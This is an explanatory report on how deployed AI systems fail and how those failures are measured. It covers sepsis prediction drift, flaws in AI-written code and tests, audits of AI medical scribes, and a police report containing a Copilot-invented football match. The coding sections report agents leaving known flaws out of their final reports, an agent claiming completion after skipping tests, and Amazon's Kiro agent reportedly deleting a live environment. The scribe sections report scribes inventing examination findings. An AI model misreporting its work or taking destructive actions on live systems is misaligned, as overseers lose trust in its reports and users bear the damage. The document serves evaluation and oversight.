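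Part of this gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

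A later study suggests that the model also relied on a shortcut. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and varied which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
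| Only those before clinicians ordered related tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from detecting doctors' suspicions. Some of the drop may also have occurred because patients' records contain less information early in a stay.

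In April 2020, as COVID-19 patients arrived, the University of Michigan switched the alert off after nurses reported too many warnings. Finlayson and colleagues attribute this to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever might now be a sign of COVID-19 instead of a bacterial infection.

Other hospitals saw more alerts too. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent. Total alerts rose by 43 percent, although there were 35 percent fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had canceled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

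Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. It clearly outperformed the first version on the same patients, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, still only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, up from 7 to 14 percent. As of August 2025, Epic said 95 healthcare organizations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

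### Why a test score may not carry over to a new site

The same study shows that the threshold a hospital needs can vary widely by site, even after local tuning. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40 percent of its cases. AUROC doesn't reveal this difference because it measures only how well a model ranks patients, not which threshold a site needs.

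Performance also depends on the mix of patients. The second version did better at the two health systems that included community or safety-net hospitals than at the two specialist academic centers. The first version had shown a similar pattern across nine hospitals, doing worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to recognize in people who are already very ill.

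Equipment can have a similar effect. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes software for detecting diabetic eye disease that caught 87 percent of cases in validation but only 60 to 80 percent in public clinics in northern India. The difference was partly due to the clinics' cameras, which don't require drops to widen the pupil and produced poorer images than those used in validation.

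A test may also count something different from what staff experience. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, without local tuning, in two ways on the same 31,951 stays. The usual method used one score per stay, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest in the whole stay. It gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about 6 false alarms for every correct alert. The other method checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. It gave an AUROC of 0.62 and about 24 false alarms for every correct alert. The second result is more informative for a nurse who has to respond to each alert as it appears, although it depends on the time window the researchers chose.

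### Ways to detect a shift, and how they fail

One method gives each input an outlier score, which measures how far it lies from the training data. This can catch a night scene sent to a model trained on daytime scenes. It can't detect when only the base rate or the meaning of the inputs changes, because each input still resembles the training data. For example, a patient with a fever in April 2020 resembled earlier patients with fevers, even though COVID-19 had become a more likely cause. Outlier scores also flag many unusual inputs that the model handles correctly.

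Drift monitoring compares whole groups of cases over time. Staff might track the average input, the spread of the model's scores or the number of alerts per day. Canale found the number of alerts more revealing than AUROC. A malware model trained on three months of files still ranked files well over the next eleven months, with an AUROC of at least 0.9986. But at a threshold set to flag 0.1 percent of harmless files, it flagged 0.35 percent in one month and 0.62 percent in another.

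A change in the number of alerts does not show what caused it, though. The 43 percent rise at the 24 hospitals could have come from more false alarms, sicker patients or both. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, also warns that a stable average can hide drift in a small group. In one month of Canale's test, the model caught 98 percent of all malware but only 70 percent of the malware from new families. Those families made up 1.3 percent of that month's malware, so they barely affected the overall rate.

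Drift is sometimes small. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively little drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model used across the US veterans' health system. A team that retrained its model after every small change in the inputs would often do so unnecessarily. To find out whether a change matters, the team needs to know how many of the model's recent answers were right.

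The most direct check is therefore to collect recent cases, find the right answers and compare them with the model's. But the right answers often arrive late, and until they do, a team can measure the model's accuracy only on older cases. A hospital may need days to confirm what was wrong with a patient, and a security team may identify a new kind of malware only months after it first appeared.

In other cases, staff never learn whether the system was right. They usually investigate the cases it flags and ignore the ones it passes, so they learn about false alarms but not about missed detections. Checking a random sample of passed cases helps, but the sample may have to be large. In the original version of the invented alert system, 10 of the 9,730 passed alerts were real attacks, and a random sample of 500 would contain none of them about 60 percent of the time.

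A model can also change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond and prevent 30 of those cases. Only 20 of the flagged patients then deteriorate, so the alert's precision appears to be 20 percent instead of 50. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that a model looks worse the more harm it helps prevent, and a hospital might abandon a good one as a result.

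With sepsis, the bias can instead make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, so a doubtful case could count as a correct prediction. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the second version was introduced, which suggests the effect was small. But the first version had already issued alerts at the same hospitals, so the earlier rates may have included some of this bias.

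Hospitals could avoid both biases by withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients, but that becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on it. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating what would have happened without treatment, and their method recovered the model's true performance in simulations. It assumes that researchers have accounted for every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, which nobody can verify. It also works only for models that make one prediction per patient or visit, so researchers can't yet use it to evaluate Epic's alert, which updates its score every 15 minutes.

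A simpler option is to run a model silently at a new site before using it, as Finlayson and colleagues recommend. Staff record its scores but don't show them to clinicians, so the scores can't influence treatment. Tuttle and colleagues' results came from an eleven-week silent run. A silent run can't show what will happen when conditions change later, and once the alerts go live, they can start to affect the answers again.

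## What goes wrong in AI-written code, and what do tests miss?

Code is easier to check than most AI outputs because a computer can run it. If a program crashes, people know something is wrong without needing a confidence score. But code can also run without crashing and do the wrong thing, and the people who rely on it may not notice for months.

### Five kinds of error

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists 87 types of problem that developers had blamed on AI tools, from invented functions to unnecessary comments. The list is based on 230 corrections on GitHub (a site where programmers share code), 453 exchanges from developers' conversations with ChatGPT, and interviews with 20 people who program with AI.

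Some AI-written code doesn't work. In one case, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot updated a script to download a newer version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Copilot got the version number right but made up the checksum, a string of characters the script uses to verify the download. The script would have downloaded the correct file and then rejected it.

Other code runs but does the wrong thing. For example, Copilot's code for an online poll sorted the options alphabetically "for no reason", according to the developer who fixed it. The poll would still have looked normal to voters.

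Insecure code works but also lets an attacker misuse it. For example, a program might copy incoming data into memory without checking that the data fits. The program works with ordinary data, but an attacker can crash it or sometimes take control of it by sending too much.

A model can also write code that uses a package that does not exist. Packages are ready-made code that programmers install, and a model may invent a plausible name for one. Installing it usually fails, but if an attacker has published malicious code under that name, the installation succeeds. Tufano and colleagues do not list invented packages as a separate type, but they found nearly 70 cases of a similar error, calls to functions or attributes that do not exist. In one conversation, ChatGPT acknowledged such a mistake, proposed several more faulty fixes and eventually returned to the original problem, all "while maintaining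 a confident explanatory style".

Finally, the code may be fine but the report about it is false or incomplete. A coding agent, which edits files and runs programs by itself, usually ends a task with a summary of what it did. If it skips the tests because a data file is missing and then reports that the task is complete, the reader will assume the code passed.

### Why passing tests is weak evidence

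A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it can catch a mistake only if that input exposes it. Suppose a test for the poll uses the options "apples, bananas, cherries". These are already in alphabetical order, so the faulty code passes even though it sorts them. The code would fail on "cherries, apples, bananas", but a programmer would choose that input only by luck or by suspecting that the order might change.

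Tests are even weaker when the model that wrote the code also wrote them. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and a model takes this to mean more than $50. Its code charges for delivery on a $50 order, and its test expects the charge. The test passes because it and the code contain the same misunderstanding. Repeated sampling has the same weakness, since the misunderstanding can appear in every sample.

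Tufano and colleagues found that when developers complained about AI-written tests on GitHub or in conversations, the problem was usually a wrong expected result. In one long conversation, ChatGPT wrote tests based on assumptions about how a function worked, although it had written the function itself earlier. The study does not measure how often a faulty test hides a matching fault in the code. But 19 of the 20 people interviewed said that AI tools produce subtle bugs hard to spot by reading the code.

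Tests that the model didn't write miss problems too. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers can merge into the shared code or send back. The maintainers didn't know which pull requests came from AI. Most of the 296 AI-written ones had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems.

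The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and said they would merge only 68 percent of them. METR, which evaluates AI models, used that figure as its baseline, so if maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's changes, METR counted this as 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

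Many of those rejections were about style or a project's conventions, which may never harm a user. But in others, the change broke other code or did not solve the problem, even though it had passed the tests. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after feedback. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Newer benchmarks try to measure directly whether a change is good enough to merge. One is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's written criteria, which include whether the change damages existing functions. The tasks are hard,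 so a low score would not show that maintainers would reject most of a model's everyday work.

### Do agents introduce more bugs than humans?

Humans also write bugs that pass tests, so none of this shows whether AI code causes more trouble than human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 agent-written pull requests with 2,275 human-written ones, all merged into popular Python projects. The agents were OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin.

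For each project, the researchers divided the time between the first and last agent pull request into four equal periods. A period could last a few days in one project and almost three months in another. In every period, a smaller share of agent changes than of human changes introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and even then it was negligible.

The agents' share also fell slightly between the second and third quarters, and the drop was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that reviewers had learned the agents' weaknesses, or that the agents themselves had improved. Bugs in the later changes may also have had less time to be found.

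The method for finding bugs is rough. The researchers searched for later changes whose descriptions included words such as "fix" or "crash", then traced the corrected lines back to the change that had introduced them. In an earlier evaluation of the same software, only 39 percent of the changes it flagged had introduced a bug, and it missed a third of the changes that had. If these mistakes are equally common for agents and humans, they make the two groups look more alike than they are. The study is reasonable evidence against a large difference between the groups, but it could easily miss a small one.

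It also covers only changes that maintainers had accepted. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimate that a pull request from Claude Code had an 84 percent chance of acceptance, and one from Devin 43 percent. Reviewers had therefore already removed many of the worst changes, so we can't tell from the results what would happen if agents' code were put into use automatically, without review. Agents may also have had easier work, since they often handled documentation and package updates.

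### What happens after the merge

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed changes by the same five agents for 90 days after maintainers merged them. The full dataset has 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, including 4,027 written by humans. One measure was how often someone later reverted (undid) a change.

| Author | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days | Compared with humans |
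|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% | Lower |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% | No clear difference |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% | No clear difference |
| Humans | 52 | 11.5% | |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% | No clear difference |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% | Higher |

Codex and Devin differed from each other more than either did from humans, so an average for "AI code" would hide the difference between them. This difference doesn't prove that Codex wrote better code, because developers choose which agent to use for which job. The figures for agents also seem to include projects that contributed no human changes, and some of those projects may rarely revert anything. Kraishan identified reverts from the wording of later changes to the same file, which misses cases where a developer rewrites the code without saying so.

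Kraishan also counted later changes to the file that each pull request had altered most. Relative to the number of lines changed, no agent's pull requests led to more later changes than human ones. Claude Code's led to the fewest, with a median of 0.5 per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for humans. However, this measure favors long pull requests. If a 50-line pull request and a 500-line one each lead to two later changes, the first has a rate of 4 per 100 lines and the second a rate of 0.4.

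Agents did better than humans on security overall. Kraishan searched the new code for patterns that often indicate a weakness, such as a password written directly into a program. These patterns appeared in 2.9 percent of agent pull requests and 4.6 percent of human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5 percent, though its pull requests were also much longer, so each had more code in which one could appear.

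AI agents can add security weaknesses even when they are only cleaning up code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 438 agent-written pull requests meant to reorganize existing code without changing what it did. An automated scanner found new security issues in 4.7 percent of the files, mostly risky coding practices rather than severe flaws. Maintainers merged 27 of the pull requests that added such issues. These figures cover only agents, so they don't show whether humans would have done better.

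### Agents copy vulnerabilities from nearby code

Searching for suspicious patterns works poorly when the problem is something missing, such as a safety check. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leave out such checks when the surrounding code also lacks them.

The researchers created 20 pairs of tasks from five real projects in C and C++, languages in which a missing check can expose a program's memory to attack. In each task, an agent had to fill in a missing piece of code. The two tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure or insecure. They then built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger the flaw.

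All five models wrote less secure code in the insecure projects. The share of working solutions without the flaw was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most affected model, the share fell from 91 to 42 percent. Only the nearby code differed, which is strong evidence that it caused the drop.

The effect was much smaller when agents did not need the existing code to do their work. In another 96 tasks, three of the models wrote a new web application, either alone or in a project with other, independent applications. Having insecure applications in the project lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with writing them alone, while having secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

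The researchers chose places with a known flaw and similar code nearby, so the 35-point gap is not an estimate for everyday programming. They did not test human programmers, who also copy from existing code.

Instructions helped only partly. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap between secure and insecure projects, while warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed it. With a general reminder about security, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw every time in the secure projects but only 68 percent of the time in the insecure ones.

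Fixing the source may therefore work better than warning the tool, as with Amazon's outdated wiki page. It could also prevent later errors, because each insecure change a maintainer accepts becomes another bad example for the next agent. Sun and colleagues warn that this could slowly make a project less secure, although their experiment covered only one round of changes.

### Problems that agents leave out of their reports

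When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models whether their vulnerable code contained any bugs, they identified the copied flaw about 70 percent of the time. Asking a model to look for bugs may therefore be more useful than asking how sure it is. But the researchers asked only models that had written the flaw, so the result does not show how often the models would report bugs in sound code.

When they weren't asked that question, the models rarely mentioned a problem. In cases where the code contained the flaw, Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in its final report 11.8 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 5.9 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did. The researchers used another language model to classify these reports, so the percentages may be slightly off. A missing warning doesn't show that a model was hiding something, because it may have detected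 the flaw only when someone asked it to look.

Software tests won't catch an incomplete report because they check the code, not the agent's report on it. An agent might skip its tests because a data file is missing. If it reports this, someone can supply the file and run the tests, but if it reports only that the work is finished, nobody has a reason to check, and a tired reviewer may be glad to believe it.

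### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

An agent can also cause damage by acting directly on a live system, before anyone has a pull request to review. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's Kiro agent did this in December 2025, interrupting AWS Cost Explorer. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarizes the report and Amazon's response.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro itself chose to delete and recreate the environment. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and called this outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable".

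Amazon blames the interruption on a misconfigured role, or set of permissions. According to The Decoder, the company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said it was "a coincidence" that AI tools were involved, and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. It said no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

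The two sides also disagree about which part of the company had the other outage. Amazon publicly replied that the claim that a second event affected AWS was "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon's explanation of the December interruption is compatible with the newspaper's, but its public reply does not address the reported deletion. The permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon has good reason to focus on permissions, because narrower ones would probably have prevented the damage whatever the agent tried to do.

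"Coincidence" is harder to accept if the Financial Times is right that the agent alone chose to delete the environment. An engineer could have deleted it by hand or written a script to do so, but then a person would have made the choice. Neither side has described the instructions Kiro received, so outsiders can't tell whether it made a poor decision or followed a poor request.

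## What goes wrong in AI summaries and reports?

Programmers can test code by running it, but the only way to test a summary is to compare it with its source. Most people read a summary so that they don't have to go through the source themselves.

### Fabrication, distortion and omission

A summary can add something that is not in its source (fabrication), change something that is there (distortion) or leave out something important (omission). Suppose a doctor makes these notes after a telephone call:

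> Mrs. Hall has had a cough for three weeks, worse at night. On Monday she stopped taking her blood pressure tablets because they made her dizzy. If the cough hasn't gone in two weeks, we may order a chest X-ray.

An AI tool then writes this summary:

> Mrs. Hall has had a cough for three weeks, worse at night. Her chest sounded clear. She will have a chest X-ray in two weeks.

The clear chest is a fabrication, since the doctor could not have listened to it over the phone. The X-ray is a distortion, because the summary presents a test the doctor might order as a definite plan. The summary also omits that Mrs. Hall has stopped taking her tablets.

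A careful reader might catch the first two errors without seeing the doctor's notes. They could ask how anyone examined a chest by telephone, or call the X-ray department and find no booking. But the summary contains no clue about the tablets, so the reader has no reason to ask about them. To find that error, they would need the original notes or a conversation with Mrs. Hall. The tablet error may be the most dangerous of the three, because the next doctor may assume that she is still taking them.

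Errors in AI summaries can be small and believable. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated patient records, includes an AI summary that correctly reported an increase in a patient's diabetes medication but gave the wrong reason for it. The summary attributed the increase to worsening diabetes, but doctors had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one well.

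A second AI model could compare a summary with its source, but current models are bad at noticing what is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of clinical notes by removing, adding or altering a fact. They then asked eight versions of an AI checker to score each note against the transcript of the consultation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the checkers' success at scoring the flawed copy lower was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones.

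The researchers suggest that AI checkers miss omissions more often than false statements because a checker can look up a false statement in the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing to look up. Models caught more omissions when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The version of this method that caught the most omissions flagged 37 percent of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the complete ones. People may not have this weakness. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors.

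### An audit of three AI scribes

An AI scribe drafts a note of a medical consultation for the clinician to review and sign. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) audited three commercial scribes on 142 consultations: 57 recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 American outpatient visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. One scribe wrote two versions of each note, so the audit covered 565 notes.

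The researchers verified at least one error in each of 177 notes, or 31.3 percent. The rate for individual products ranged from 21 to 42 percent, but the products can't be fairly ranked by these rates because one received transcripts and the others received audio. The rate also varied by type of consultation, with 43 percent for the British recordings and 14 percent for the smallest set of written scenarios, so a different mix of consultations would have changed the overall rate.

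Errors about allergies and medication were the largest group, with 111 of the 618 verified findings. One note listed half the paracetamol dose that the clinician had specified. Another replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed this might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

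The next largest group, 93 findings, was invented names and sexes. One scribe's note named a patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, when the scribe could not make out the real name. Other notes, all from one product, left out a diagnosis the clinician had stated aloud.

Two of the scribes also described physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. In one, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note included examination findings about a rash. Other notes recorded plans as completed actions, such as a heart tracing that the patient still had to arrange with reception. One clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as fitted.

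None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in a real clinic would often supply the name, sex and date. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8 percent. The invented details still show scribes filling gaps with specifics instead of leaving them blank, but the researchers did not count how often the scribes left a gap or marked something as unknown.

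The 31.3 percent rate is for drafts, and the audit did not measure how many errors a clinician would correct before signing. It also did not include human-written notes of the same consultations.

### How one instruction changed the results

Models did most of the work of finding and verifying these errors. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of error in eleven of the searches and for anything else in the twelfth. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to investigate.

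Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately compared each suspected error with the full note and transcript. They were told to reject it if there was any defensible reason to. If they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided. Only 618 remained, about one in ten. Some were the same error found by different searches, and by one estimate about 265 were distinct.

The researchers then tested how much the result depended on the strict instruction. They took 1,295 of the suspected errors, from 115 notes, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again with a more lenient instruction. The new instruction was to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts were the same.

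| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of suspected errors that Claude Opus 5 verified from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Much of the difference comes from errors whose importance is debatable. For example, the strict panel verified about 4 percent of suspected cases of text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer verified 88.5 percent. Most reviewers would want to move the text, but one could easily argue that leaving it would do no harm.

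Two clinicians, one of them a study author, each checked a separate sample of the results. The author upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and the other clinician upheld all 12. They also checked possible errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all of them genuine: nine in the author's sample and four in the other clinician's.

This suggests that the strict count is too low. But the clinicians accepted almost everything they saw, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that people who check flagged errors may tend to agree with the flag. The audit is good evidence that these scribes make serious errors, but the 31.3 percent figure comes from one strict standard, and a reasonable reviewer could arrive at a much higher rate.

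### What physicians found in real use

Physicians who check notes from their own appointments have an advantage over an outside reviewer, because they may remember what a note leaves out. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. They rated 356 of the 7,545 notes it drafted, usually on the day of the visit.

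One study of medical notes written by an AI scribe found omissions in 18 percent of them and hallucinations, meaning information that nobody had discussed, in 11.5 percent. Another 9.3 percent contained "accidental inclusions", where the scribe misattributed something from the visit or included it by mistake. One note, for example, recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

Most of the errors were mild or moderate, and 68 percent of the notes raised no concerns. But 19 notes, or 5.3 percent, had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. These included a wrong medication dose and a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

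The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had requested, so the sample may not be typical. Memory is also a less complete record than a transcript. In the scribe vendor's editing data for 960 notes, physicians left 15 percent unchanged. Some of these may have needed no changes, but the data don't show whether anyone checked them.

In a 2025 pilot at Stanford, fabrication was much rarer. A system called MedAgentBrief, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read physicians' notes overnight and drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays. Physicians used its text for 57 percent of 384 discharges. They gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries, reporting missing information in 25, factual mistakes in 20 and invented content in only 2, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

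The system's design probably helped. It worked from written notes, so it did not have to guess at inaudible words. It also checked its own drafts for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source note, so physicians could easily verify the statement. The pilot did not test these features separately, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

None of these features would necessarily prevent omissions. Some of the missing information concerned events after the overnight draft, and some was in laboratory or pathology records that the system did not read, so even a perfect summary of the notes would have left it out. In other cases, the information was in the notes but the model had not treated it as important.

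The physicians judged that 88 of the 100 drafts had no potential for harm and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford University (2026) reports that this draft left out a completed course of antibiotics. Two independent investigators later concluded that the case posed no risk, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Physicians gave feedback on 40 percent of the summaries they used but only 7 percent of those they didn't, so the results may underrepresent the worst drafts.

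### Why published error rates differ so much

Some studies count errors per sentence, and others count notes with at least one error. The largest sentence-by-sentence study that Fox and colleagues cite found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of the sentences in AI-written notes. This sounds far better than an error in 31 percent of notes, but the two figures could describe the same scribe. In a note of 25 sentences, if errors were independent of each other, the chance of at least one would be

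1 − (1 − 0.0147)^25 ≈ 0.31

In practice, errors tend to occur together in the same notes, so fewer notes would contain one. But the error rate per sentence will almost always look much lower than the rate per note.

The share of errors that are omissions is also easy to misread. It was 23 percent in the August 2026 audit, but between 54 and 86 percent in three earlier audits by human reviewers. The new audit's reviewing models upheld only 6 percent of the suspected omissions, compared with 25 percent of the suspected fabrications. Fabrications are easier to prove, because a reviewer can often argue that a missing fact did not need to be in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models had rejected a quarter because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even if a doctor might not look there.

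When the researchers instead counted the share of notes with an omission, they found 15.4 percent, close to the 18 percent that Taylor and colleagues found. This doesn't confirm either figure, because the products and reviewers were different, but the wide gap between studies mostly disappears when they count the same thing.

Studies also define hallucination differently. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of AI scribes, notes that some count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies. A reasonable inference may or may not be counted as a hallucination. For example, if a patient mentions taking insulin, a note might state that the patient has diabetes even though nobody said so. In one vendor's study, treating clinically reasonable inferences as supported cut the share of notes with a flagged error from 35.2 to 9.1 percent.

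A hospital deciding whether to use a scribe also needs to know how often people make the same kinds of error. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, compared summaries of 100 hospital stays without telling reviewers who had written them. Practical Reviews reports an average of 2.9 errors per summary for ChatGPT-4 and 1.8 for physicians.

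The US Veterans Health Administration also compared AI with people, using notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote from recordings of five standardized visits. The human notes scored higher in every case, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). But on the simulated patient records mentioned earlier, AI summaries had the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. Reviewers found inaccuracies in the clinicians' summaries too, including one significant omission. The evidence favors human authors overall, but it doesn't support treating their notes as a perfect standard.

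### A football match that never took place

Unlike a consultation, which has a transcript, a police report may combine dozens of sources, and a reader often can't tell which one a sentence came from. In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England advised on a match between Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, and the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv. On October 16, a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council recommended that no away fans attend. After public criticism, the group arranged to reconsider on October 24 and asked the police for a written report.

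The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom was against West Ham on November 9, 2023, but no such match took place. According to Cooke (2026), *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, a member of the force told inspectors that the error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool, and called it "an AI hallucination".

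The police did not mention the match to the advisory group until after its first decision, so the false claim can't have persuaded the group to exclude the fans on October 16. But other output from Copilot may have influenced that decision. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, found that a police letter of October 10 included questionable claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. The report says some of the letter's information came from an AI search but doesn't identify exactly which claims did.

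Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the later report and attributes only the invented match to AI. Several of the others are distortions. For example, the police reported that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told inspectors that only one person, a Maccabi supporter, had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

The report also put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000. Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when talking about a different match, in Paris. The then chief constable later described the 5,000 as a "professional assumption".

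The committee describes the report's false claims about the fans as "partly AI-generated", so AI may have contributed to more than one of these errors. But AI does not explain the whole pattern of errors. Cooke concluded that the police were subject to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits an existing belief. Officers may have accepted an invented match more easily because it appeared in an account they already believed.

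The force had a dedicated intelligence structure that could have checked the material, but Cooke found that not all of the report had passed through it. The officer responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The letter does not say whether the Copilot result was among the unchecked material. A simple check of Maccabi's past fixtures would have exposed the error.

Senior officers then had trouble finding out where the claim came from. On December 1, the chief constable told Parliament that the match came from "social media scraping", and on January 6 he blamed a Google search and said the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorized and that senior officers had not initially known about it. Once someone copies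 an AI-generated claim into a report, it looks like every other sentence, so people higher up can't tell that it needs a different kind of check unless the author records where it came from.

### Nonexistent cases in a parole decision

Susan Neill-Fraser served 13 years in prison for murdering her partner and has been on parole in Tasmania since 2022. She says she is innocent. The state's parole board later restricted her from saying so publicly, including to the media, and the Human Rights Law Centre announced a court challenge on her behalf in *Legal challenge against Tasmanian parole board’s new gag order against Susan Neill-Fraser* (2025). According to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026), the state conceded in September 2026 that conditions imposed in December 2024 and May 2025 were invalid, and the Supreme Court of Tasmania declared them invalid.

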